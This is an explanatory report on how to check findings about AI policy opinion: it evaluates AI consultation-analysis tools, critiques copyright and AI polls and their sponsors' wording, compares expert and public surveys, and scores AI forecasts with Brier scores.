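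The British government has published more than most governments about the accuracy of AI tools for analysing consultation responses. Its main tool, Consult, groups the responses to each question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had around 2,000 responses. They work for the government unit that built the tool, but they published enough detail for outsiders to dispute their findings.

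Six Scottish officials divided the responses between them and corrected the themes that Consult had assigned. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted with the share of the official's themes that Consult found. If an official assigns themes A, B and C to a response and Consult assigns only A and B, all of Consult's themes are right but it has found two of the official's three, so the F1 score is 2 / (1/1 + 3/2), or 0.8.

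A score of 0.76 is close to the 0.81 that two human reviewers reached against each other in an earlier test. The comparison probably makes the tool look a little better than it is, because the Scottish officials saw its answers before giving their own. The median review took 23 seconds, and a busy person shown a plausible list of themes will tend to accept it. A fairer test has people code the responses without seeing the tool's output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes tests of a second government tool using both methods. Without human help, that tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified, according to Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool*.

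Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes is what matters for policy, and that the tool's errors barely affected it. On the question they chose as an illustration, no theme moved by more than one place. But two pairs of neighbouring themes swapped places, including the top two. Consult put theme A first, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277, while the officials put B first, with 329 to A's 250. The most common reason is the sort of finding that goes into a ministerial summary, and by the officials' count a summary that named A would have been wrong.

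Later in 2025 the Independent Water Commission used Consult. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool "agreed with one or both" of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because the tool had two chances to match whenever the groups differed. It could match both groups only when they agreed with each other, so its average agreement with a single group was at most (83 + 55) / 2, or 69%, and could have been much lower. The notes to the press release give a proper comparison, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between the tool and each group, against 0.74 between the groups. The tool still did well, but by a smaller margin than the main text suggests. THINK Digital Partners' *Government built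 AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) repeated the 83% and the 55% without the words "one or both".

Consult sorted the Commission's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking its work. That is about 1.6 seconds for each of the roughly 50,000 responses, so they must have checked a sample or looked mainly at the themes. The Commission's policy staff individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. That is sensible, but it means that a human may not read the forms filled in by members of the public. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they will still review the themes.

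Canada used language models to classify consultation responses, whereas Britain had officials read the ones on copyright. In October 2025 the Canadian government held a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy and received more than 11,000 submissions, about as many as the 80 British officials had read. The models came from several companies, including Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All four have a commercial interest in Canada's AI strategy, though there is no evidence that this affected the results. A blind spot shared by the models, such as the one about labour unions, is probably likelier than a company tampering with its model, and it would make using four models instead of one less useful than it seems. Canada could address this by having people code a few hundred of the submissions blind and publishing how often they agreed with the models for each kind of respondent.

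### What a list of themes leaves out

In the Scottish test, Consult's handling of unusual reasons matters more than the average score. Officials could mark a response "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list of themes. They did so 793 times, and Consult did so 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which means the tool had recorded no reason when a reader could see that the person had given an unusual one.

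Some of the 793 were mistakes, or responses that officials had marked "Other" simply because they were negative. The officials also said afterwards that most of the missing reasons had been on Consult's original long list, before it was condensed and they edited it over several rounds. So people caused part of the loss, and Makinson and colleagues suggest keeping more of the long list.

That would help with moderately rare points, but any list short enough to use will leave out some points. The final lists had between 10 and 18 themes per question, and in the question discussed above the rarest theme had 10 mentions by the officials' count. A point made by only one person could not get its own theme. This is fine for describing what respondents generally think, but it is a bad way to find out whether the draft policy contains a mistake.

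Thousands of respondents to the copyright consultation wrote about consent and pay, but hardly anyone raised two questions that must be answered to draft a workable opt-out. University College London's Institute of Brand and Innovation Law asked what happens if an owner opts out after a developer has already copied the work. Others asked what happens when one co-author of a song opts out and the other doesn't. Officials who had read every response discussed both questions at some length in the UK government's March report, whereas a chart of the ten most common themes would have put them under "concerns about opt-out".

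The Scottish officials hoped to review only a share of responses in future. Checking a sample is a good way to estimate how often the tool mislabels a common theme, but it won't reliably catch rare points. If officials read a random 10% of responses, they have a 10% chance of seeing a point that one person made and a 27% chance of seeing a point that three people made. The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes, which its developers call "golden insights". This is a good idea, but a tool that finds 75% of the themes people find may do worse on those that appear only once.

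To find mistakes in the draft, officials could instead check each response for a factual claim that would change the draft if it were true. Sorting by theme shows only what a response is about. A language model can check 50,000 responses this way as cheaply as it can sort them, and people can then read the few hundred it flags. Many of those will be nonsense, but that is acceptable because a wrongly flagged response takes an official a minute to read, while a missed one might lead to a court case. Officials can test the method by planting a few responses that point out a real but obscure flaw in the draft and seeing how many the tool finds.

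If the "Other" category in a published summary holds only 1% of responses to an open question about a complicated policy, the sorting has probably forced unusual answers into familiar themes. When the government also publishes the responses, as the US did with the comments on its AI Action Plan, specialists can look for anything they think the summary missed.

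## Checking the findings against surveys

However carefully officials read consultation responses, they can't tell from them how many people who stayed silent would agree. A survey of a random sample can estimate that. The pollster picks people by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole target population, such as home addresses, and can then also estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. For a share p among n people picked at random, the 95% margin of error is about

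1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way when the measured share is near 50%, and halving that margin takes four times as many people.

*How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by the British research organisation NatCen, describes a November 2024 survey of a panel recruited by random selection. Many commercial polls use volunteers instead. YouGov, for example, runs an online panel that anyone can join, and weights the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for everything that makes someone join an online panel, and comfort with technology is probably one of those things.

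Weighting also reduces precision. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a survey of 2,911 UK adults, for which YouGov collected the data in December 2025. Stone gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, the same as for a random sample of about 1,300 people, so the design effect is roughly 2. Part of this loss was deliberate, because Stone recruited extra voters in marginal constituencies and extra people from two ethnic minority groups, then gave them less weight in the national figures.

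Margins of error are wider for subgroups than for the full sample. Stone presents it as counterintuitive that parents of children under 18 were less concerned about AI's effect on children than other adults were (38% compared with 41%). The margin for parents alone must be larger than the full sample's 2.7 points, so the two groups may not differ.

Surveys also lack depth. Most people in a random sample have never thought about how an opt-out from AI training would work, and they answer in a few seconds. Some respondents to the UK's copyright consultation knew the subject well enough to point out that two co-authors of a song might disagree about opting out, a problem no poll would have turned up.

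### Same question, same population, same date

To find out how far self-selection distorted a consultation, a researcher should put the same question to a random sample of the target population while the consultation is open. The poll needs the same answer options and a short neutral explanation, since the people polled won't have read the government's paper. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, self-selection is the most likely reason. If the poll's wording or date also differs from the consultation's, the researcher can't tell how much of the gap comes from self-selection.

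Stone's report treats answers to different survey questions as a single trend. In Stone's survey, 85% agreed that Britain needs strong laws to make AI safe, rather than trusting companies to innovate responsibly. Stone describes this as the latest point on a line that rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. But according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the two earlier figures are the shares of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Someone could want strong laws even if no law would make them more comfortable. The 62% and 72% figures are comparable because both surveys measured comfort, but the difference between 72% and 85% may not reflect an increase in either comfort or support for strong laws.

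Polls on AI and copyright from different months between October 2024 and March 2026 can reasonably be compared with the UK consultation, provided they asked about the same thing, because answers changed little over that period. YouGov put the question in *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024) to 5,406 British adults in October 2024, two months before the consultation opened, and put the same question to 9,816 adults in March 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The share choosing each of the five answers changed by no more than four points, even though the consultation and a long campaign by rights holders took place between the two polls.

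### Polls on AI and copyright

Four other British polls asked about AI training, and in each case somebody else chose the question.

| Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset Tech and YouGov | Reset Tech, a campaigning nonprofit | Nationally representative | Making AI companies pay royalties to creators whose work they train on | 72% in favour |
| Cambridge University Press & Assessment and YouGov | A publisher | 2,221 adults | Making companies pay for what they have used | 67% in favour, 9% against |
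| Stone | Philanthropic funders | 2,911 adults | Restricting training unless creators give permission and receive payment, or allowing access to keep the UK competitive | 70% for restriction, 17% for access |
| CCIA and Freshwater Strategy | A technology trade association | British voters | Letting AI models "learn" from publicly available online content | Support exceeded opposition by 14 points |

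The details come from Arts Professional's *AI campaigners encourage government to protect copyright* (2024), InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, Stone's report, and CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

In the UK consultation, 88% of those who used the online portal wanted developers to need a licence in all cases. That is well above 67% or 70%, but much of the gap comes from people with no view on AI training, whom pollsters record as "don't know" but who don't fill in consultations. In the publisher's poll, 76% of people took a side, and 67 of those 76 favoured payment, which is also 88%. In Stone's survey, 80% of those who took a side favoured restriction. For that 80% to become 88%, supporters of restriction needed to be only about 1.8 times as likely as opponents to respond to the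 consultation. If the public had been evenly split, supporters would have needed to be about seven times as likely to respond.

The consultation also leaned the same way as the public on disclosure. In the Reset Tech poll, 80% said that AI companies should have to publish what they trained their models on, compared with over 90% in the consultation. On both subjects, though, the consultation didn't show how many people were undecided. Only 36% of Stone's respondents strongly preferred restriction, so a minister who reads "88%" may overestimate how settled public opinion is.

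The numbers make these matches look closer than they are. A licence lets the owner refuse, while a duty to pay doesn't, so someone who wants a levy on AI companies could back payment in the poll and reject licensing in the consultation. Stone's first statement combines permission with payment, so it leaves no answer for people who want only one.

Stone also writes that fewer than one in five members of the public support the opt-out that the government preferred at the time of the consultation, but the survey didn't offer respondents that option. The 17% Stone counts as supporters had agreed that "lawful access" for companies was necessary to keep the UK competitive, a statement that didn't mention any right to refuse. Some people who chose restriction might have accepted an opt-out as a compromise, and some who chose access might have found an opt-out too restrictive.

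### How a sponsor's wording changes the answer

CCIA's poll points in the opposite direction from the others. Its respondents considered whether AI models should be allowed to "learn" from "publicly available online content", and CCIA's examples of such content include blogs, images and news articles. Most of that material is under copyright, but the description makes it sound free to use. "Learn" is also a gentler word than "train" or "copy", and the description in CCIA's announcement mentions neither creators nor money. YouGov's question leans towards creators, because it refers to companies that "scrape" content to teach their models to "create similar content", which makes the threat to creators obvious.

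The form of a question also affects the answers. Stone made respondents choose between two statements because people tend to agree with a statement presented on its own. That tendency may have raised support in CCIA's poll if Freshwater Strategy asked about one proposal at a time. It may equally have raised support for payment in the polls for Reset Tech and the publisher.

Readers can't settle this from CCIA's announcement, which gives neither the exact question nor the sample size. Freshwater Strategy (2026) puts the full results, methods and dates in a separate download, which is worth reading before repeating the headline. The announcement also gives the result only as support minus opposition. The headline that "British voters back" reform would fit a 14-point lead of 50% to 36%, or one of 42% to 28% with many undecided.

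CCIA's figures imply that opposition exceeded support by about 35 points among voters who don't use AI assistants, a result its announcement leaves out. It reports that 68% of voters use AI assistants, and that support exceeded opposition by 37 points among AI users, compared with 14 points among all voters. CCIA expects the case for AI-friendly rules to strengthen as more people use AI, but this assumes that using AI changes people's minds. People who already liked the idea of AI may have started using it sooner. Stone found a similar gap, with 31% of those who had used AI tools excited about the technology, compared with 11% of those who hadn't, and the same two explanations apply. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by surveying the same people again after some of the non-users had started using AI.

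Each side has also surveyed its own people. In CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025), 99% of 500 developers, investors and others in the UK's AI sector said AI development relies on mining publicly available data. That claim comes close to describing how the technology works, and a developer who pays for licences could agree with it. In a survey by the ALCS, which collects royalties for British writers, 91% of 13,574 members wanted developers to ask permission and 96% wanted payment, according to Publishers Weekly.

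The 91% figure for members of the public with an opinion is very close to the consultation's 88%. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the government noted that the consultation preferences partly reflected the large response from individual creators and the creative industries, and that respondents from the technology sector favoured the two options for a new exception. The 88% is therefore informative about what creators want, but its closeness to the public figure is partly luck.

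A sponsor rarely needs to falsify a poll, because it can choose the wording and which results to announce. Readers should ask who paid and look for the complete question and every answer, including "don't know". When rival polls conflict, the best remedy is for their sponsors to write a questionnaire together. If they can't agree on the wording, the pollster can give each version to a random half of the sample, and the difference between the halves will show how much the wording matters. A question on AI training might read: "Developers train AI systems on large collections of writing, pictures and music, much of it under copyright. Should they have to get permission first, should they be free to use a work unless its owner objects, or should they be free to use any work?" The pollster should vary the order of the answers and offer "don't know".

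### Experts and the public

The lack of a complete list of AI experts affects surveys as much as interviews. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, was open about this problem in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. For the experts, Pew approached people who lived in the United States, worked on AI, and had written for or presented at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024. eWeek reports that 1,013 experts took part.

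| View of the increased use of AI in daily life | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Neither | 38% | 38% |

Pew weighted the public's answers to match the US population. It couldn't do that for the experts, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. It warned that the experts' answers represent only those who responded.

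Even so, a difference in who replied is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If 51% of all the experts had been more concerned than excited, the same share as among the public, the other experts would have had to be almost six times as likely to reply as the concerned ones to bring the share down to 15%. Campaigns can produce ratios like that in a consultation, but no campaign drives replies to a pollster's questionnaire. The 15% figure could easily be several points out, but the experts were, on the whole, much less worried than the public about AI in daily life.

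This doesn't show that the public is wrong, because whether someone is excited or concerned depends partly on what they expect to happen and partly on how it will affect them. A machine-learning researcher and an illustrator could predict the same future and feel differently about it, since only the illustrator is likely to lose work. An interviewer could ask each of them which part of that future they had in mind. According to eWeek, both groups in Pew's surveys wanted more personal control over AI and doubted that regulation would be adequate.

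The figures are from 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. In a national poll released in March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) still found more concern than excitement about AI among US adults. Experts' views may have changed more than the public's, since experts see new systems sooner.

Many surveys of experts get few replies, which is a bigger worry than random error. In Field's survey, 77% of the 111 respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If they had been randomly selected, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 points. But only about a tenth of the people Field emailed answered. The share who agreed among everyone emailed would be about 8% if all the rest disagreed and about 98% if they all agreed. Both extremes are implausible, but the margin of error doesn't account for any of the uncertainty about people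 who didn't reply. A survey answered by a tenth of its sample has the same weakness as interviews with whoever agreed to talk, even if its precise figures make it look more scientific.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 members of the US public with those of 100 "AI influencers" from Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. It found that the public feared AI getting out of control, while the influencers emphasised regulation. The public sample came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and matched the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

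The two groups were asked different questions. Members of the public rated their fear and hope from 0 to 10 and then wrote down what they feared and hoped for. Time's journalists had interviewed the influencers in 2023, tailoring each conversation to the person's achievements, and three of the researchers later sorted passages from the published interviews into hopes and fears. An official whom Time had chosen for work on regulation would naturally talk about regulation. An influencer with no recorded fear of losing control of AI may have that fear but not have been asked about it.

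Moreira and colleagues also suggest that the influencers talk about regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from their interest in making money. Neither the interviews nor the survey can show that motive, and the influencers include academics and artists as well as chief executives. The survey was careful to have participants record their own hopes and fears before they saw any of the influencers' views, so those views couldn't have shaped their answers. But when participants later ranked hopes and fears, they chose only from items that influencers had mentioned, so a worry that no influencer had raised couldn't appear in the ranking. Sending the influencers the same short form would have made the comparison much stronger, even if only 30 had filled it in.

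### Surveying and interviewing the same people

After its expert survey, Pew held 30 in-depth interviews with experts who had taken part, between October and November 2024. Pew said these interviews don't represent experts as a whole and were meant to let people explain their views in more detail. Interviewing people after surveying them lets a researcher check whether someone who ticked "more excited than concerned" says the same thing in an interview.

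Stone combined a survey with five focus groups. When the survey asked who would benefit most from AI, 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations, 10% chose working people and the middle class, and 22% weren't sure. Respondents couldn't answer that everyone would benefit about equally, so the question may have pushed some people towards choosing the rich. But Stone reports that participants in all five focus groups raised the same idea unprompted. One parent expected companies to make ordinary people dependent on AI and then save money on salaries. The focus groups are decent evidence that the 68% reflects a belief people already held, though they can't show whether the true figure is 68% or 55%.

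Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI*, tested how much the method matters by collecting opinions from staff and students at Ulster University in three ways. A questionnaire ended with an optional comment box, which 292 people used to write about AI and 456 left empty. Other comments came from Padlet, an online noticeboard where people could reply to one another. Eleven people who had filled in the questionnaire also joined one of three focus groups.

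The researchers first scored every written comment as positive, neutral or negative, and found no significant difference between any two groups of staff and students. They then counted the words in the same comments. "Tool" and "work" were the most common words for everybody, but in the questionnaire the next most common was "coursework" for students and "training" for staff. The two analyses gave different impressions because people can feel equally positive about AI while worrying about different parts of it.

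The scoring had a subtler problem. Software scored the comments, and researchers checked the scores by hand. One person wrote that they had little experience of AI but thought it could be helpful. The software marked this as negative, apparently because the person admitted to inexperience, while the researcher marked it as positive. The software was measuring the comment's tone rather than the writer's view of AI, which the researcher was judging. The software and researchers agreed on 79% of comments, and the counts that Gerard and colleagues print give a kappa of about 0.68. That slightly overstates the agreement, because they didn't count disagreements over comments that mixed praise and criticism.

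In the focus groups, a larger share of students' remarks supported AI, while staff remarks were more often critical or neutral. But when the researchers read the transcripts closely, they found that support staff were about as positive as students and that teaching staff were divided. An average score for "staff" hides this difference. Teachers also thought that students didn't understand the limitations of AI, while most of the students described those limitations and how they worked around them, a mismatch that no score would reveal.

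Only three teachers and four students and researchers took part in the two focus groups, too few to show that Ulster's students in general use AI carefully. Students who volunteer to discuss AI are also probably among the more thoughtful users. The written comments came from many more people, but only 31 were teaching staff, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that teachers and students feel the same. The university could use the focus groups to write a better survey question, such as whether students check the references a chatbot gives them, and put it to a random sample of students.

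### Finding out why the results differ

A survey and a set of interviews can disagree because they measured different things, in which case neither can be used to correct the other. Pew found that 15% of experts were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, while Field found that 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These results can both be true, because an expert can be delighted with AI translation and still want colleagues to study the worst cases. The two surveys also defined experts differently, and Field's included many safety researchers.

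A disagreement between interviews and a survey is more informative when both put the same question to the same population. Suppose 12 of 20 engineers at AI companies tell an interviewer that a proposed reporting deadline is unworkable, but only 20% agree when a pollster puts the same question to 400 engineers drawn at random from the same companies. If 20% is right, the probability that 12 or more of 20 randomly chosen engineers would call the deadline unworkable is about 1 in 10,000, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

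The researcher can then ask the 20 interviewees to fill in the survey. If 12 of them again call the deadline unworkable, they really do differ from their colleagues. Perhaps they all belong to one circle of critics, and the 20% is the better guide to opinion in the companies. Or perhaps they are the engineers who write incident reports, and the other 400 were mostly guessing. In that case the 12 deserve more weight on whether the deadline would work, even though they are a minority. Asking the 400 whether they have ever written such a report would help distinguish these explanations.

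If only four of the 20 call the rule unworkable on the form, the same people have answered the interviewer and the questionnaire differently. They may have been trying to please an interviewer who seemed hostile to the rule. Or they may have changed their minds during the interview, after working through what they would have to do in the first 72 hours after an incident, and then filled in the form without thinking it through again. The researcher can check in the transcripts whether each person's first objection followed a leading remark or a worked example.

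## Checking the findings against forecasts and outcomes

Interviews and surveys record what people expect, but they can't show whether those people are right. Researchers can check a prediction against later events if it was written down in terms specific enough to be proved wrong. People rarely talk that way, so the interviewer usually has to get a more specific prediction from them before the interview ends.

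### Turning a statement into a forecast

Suppose a trade association says that a new reporting rule "will drive AI firms abroad". Almost any outcome would fit this claim, because the association hasn't said how many firms would go or by when. The researcher could ask the association for the probability that, by 31 December 2029, at least five of the 50 largest AI firms now based in Britain will have moved their headquarters to another country.

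Some firms would move anyway, so the association should give one probability for the case where the rule passes and another for the case where it doesn't. If the answers are 40% and 35%, the association is attributing only five percentage points to the rule, far less than its original sentence implied. The researcher can check only one of the forecasts, since the government will either adopt the rule or not.

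The researcher also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the forecasting institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

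Dan Mayland, a forecaster who works with the institute, explains his approach to the same question in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He looked for "almost legalistic" details and found that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier. A proof therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he gave that date a 2% chance.

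AI has since solved two of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians used proof-checking software to confirm that every step was valid. But the Clay Institute can't recognise either result before September 2028, so the correct answer to the 2027 question is still "no". Someone who read only "10% by 2027", and not the exact question, would think the experts had been badly wrong.

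### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast, because the event either happens or doesn't.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

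Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The experts' 10% for 2027 will score 0.01 under the Clay Institute's rule. If the question had been whether a verified proof would exist by then, the same 10% would score 0.81.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose five of ten AI bills become law. One lobbyist gave every bill a 50% chance. Another gave five bills an 80% chance, and four of them passed; she gave the other five a 20% chance, and one passed. Both were perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.16 (lower is better), because only the second could tell likely bills from unlikely ones.

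The score also rewards honesty. If an interviewee really believes that an event has probability q but tells the researcher p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A lobbyist who privately thinks a rule has a 10% chance of driving a company out, but says 50% for effect, raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.25. This deters exaggeration only if somebody keeps the scores and publishes them.

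### Gladstone's 4% to 20%

Gladstone's 2024 report for the State Department included probability estimates. According to Egan, Gladstone asked AI experts at the leading laboratories how likely they privately thought it was that an AI incident could have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias.

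Edouard Harris, the report's lead author, described the question differently online. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi (2024) quotes him as saying that the team had "quietly polled a handful of frontier AI researchers" in December about the chance of ending up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024.

These are different events. Everyone would have noticed an incident with global and irreversible effects by the end of 2024, but the world could be on a path to catastrophe for years before anyone knew. It is also unclear how bad an outcome had to be to count as "catastrophic". Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks in their summary as risks of catastrophic events "up to and including" human extinction, which sets no lower limit. Zvi thought 4% to 20% would be absurdly high for an existential catastrophe in a single year, but he found the low end reasonable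 if "catastrophic" meant what he understood Anthropic to mean by it, at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

Nobody has reported an AI incident in 2024 with global and irreversible effects. On Egan's wording, the 4% estimate therefore has a Brier score of 0.0016 and the 20% estimate has a score of 0.04. The first score is 25 times better, but this is hardly any evidence that the person who gave the 4% estimate is the better judge. A year without such an incident had a 96% chance if the true risk was 4% and an 80% chance if it was 20%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by only 0.96 / 0.80, or 1.2 to 1. It would take 17 independent questions like this one, all without an incident, to push the odds past 20 to 1.

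The range is also weak evidence of what laboratory staff in general believe. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so staff who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand had less reason to get in touch.

### How experts and practised forecasters have done

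Researchers need many people answering many questions to judge forecasters. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in one of these subjects. Others were "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly about geopolitics. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument.

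By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 questions, and it scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
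|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so scepticism about technology alone doesn't explain their Olympiad forecasts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

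Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Similarly, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude extrapolation did.

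The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical member's, though it still didn't beat the trend rule. So a report that uses forecasts from 30 interviewees should give the median, the spread and the number of people, rather than the most striking answer. The researcher should also work out where the current trend leads and ask each interviewee why they expect a different result.

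In June 2025 the institute started a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The researchers chose the kind of people policymakers would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panellists give a median and a range, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

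Differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, which is somewhat reassuring for an interviewer who reached more economists than computer scientists. Individual experts still disagreed. On the Millennium question, a quarter of them gave at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The panel has also tended to underestimate progress, at least in mathematics and software. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about a METR benchmark that measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours three days before the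 survey closed.

### Predictions about FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Several members of the forecasting institute's panel noted in their *Wave 2* answers, given in August and September 2025, that models solved under 10% of Tier 4. By January 2026, all models together had solved 17 of its 48 private problems, or 35%, according to the *Epoch impact report 2025* (2026). Epoch has since revised Tier 4, which now has 43 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

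In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about the easier Tiers 1 to 3. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts thought a score of 90% or more was the most likely result by then. By June 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave a 99% chance that a model would score at least 80% on those tiers within the year (*What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*). If the traders were right, the experts' forecast was much closer than the public's but still about four years too late.

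Even a forecast for the same year could go out of date within weeks. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* showed a 16% chance of a score of 80% or more by December. Weeks later, a second Manifold market put the chance at 98.9%, presumably because a new result had come out. If the best score for 2026 is at least 80%, those two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.0001. The later traders had more information and weren't necessarily better judges, so a researcher should compare only forecasts made at about the same time.

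Forecasters who specialised in AI did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had answered a survey around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

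Not every forecast about AI is too cautious. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very fast progress from the same team. The benchmark questions also aren't independent, because the same improvement in models can raise several scores at once, so ten underestimates of benchmark scores may amount to little more than one mistake.

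One prediction from an interested party turned out better than the panel's. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press coverage later suggested that he meant Navier-Stokes. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited his statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed company statements. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis had the date about right, although OpenAI released the solution, some 20 months after his statement.

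As a chief executive, Hassabis gains from such a claim, so it deserved less weight. But he also knew what his own mathematicians were trying, and the president of the Clay Institute probably didn't. Mayland gave the statement more weight than anything else, and his 40% forecast for 2030 was twice the median expert's.

### Warnings that firms will leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. OpenAI signed the code of practice that accompanies them and kept offering ChatGPT in the EU.

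Altman attached no probability to his warning, so it can't be scored. An official who took it to mean a 30% chance that OpenAI would withdraw ChatGPT from the EU by the end of 2025 would have scored 0.09, and one who said 3% would have scored 0.0009. As with Gladstone's estimates, one question isn't enough to tell which official was the better judge.

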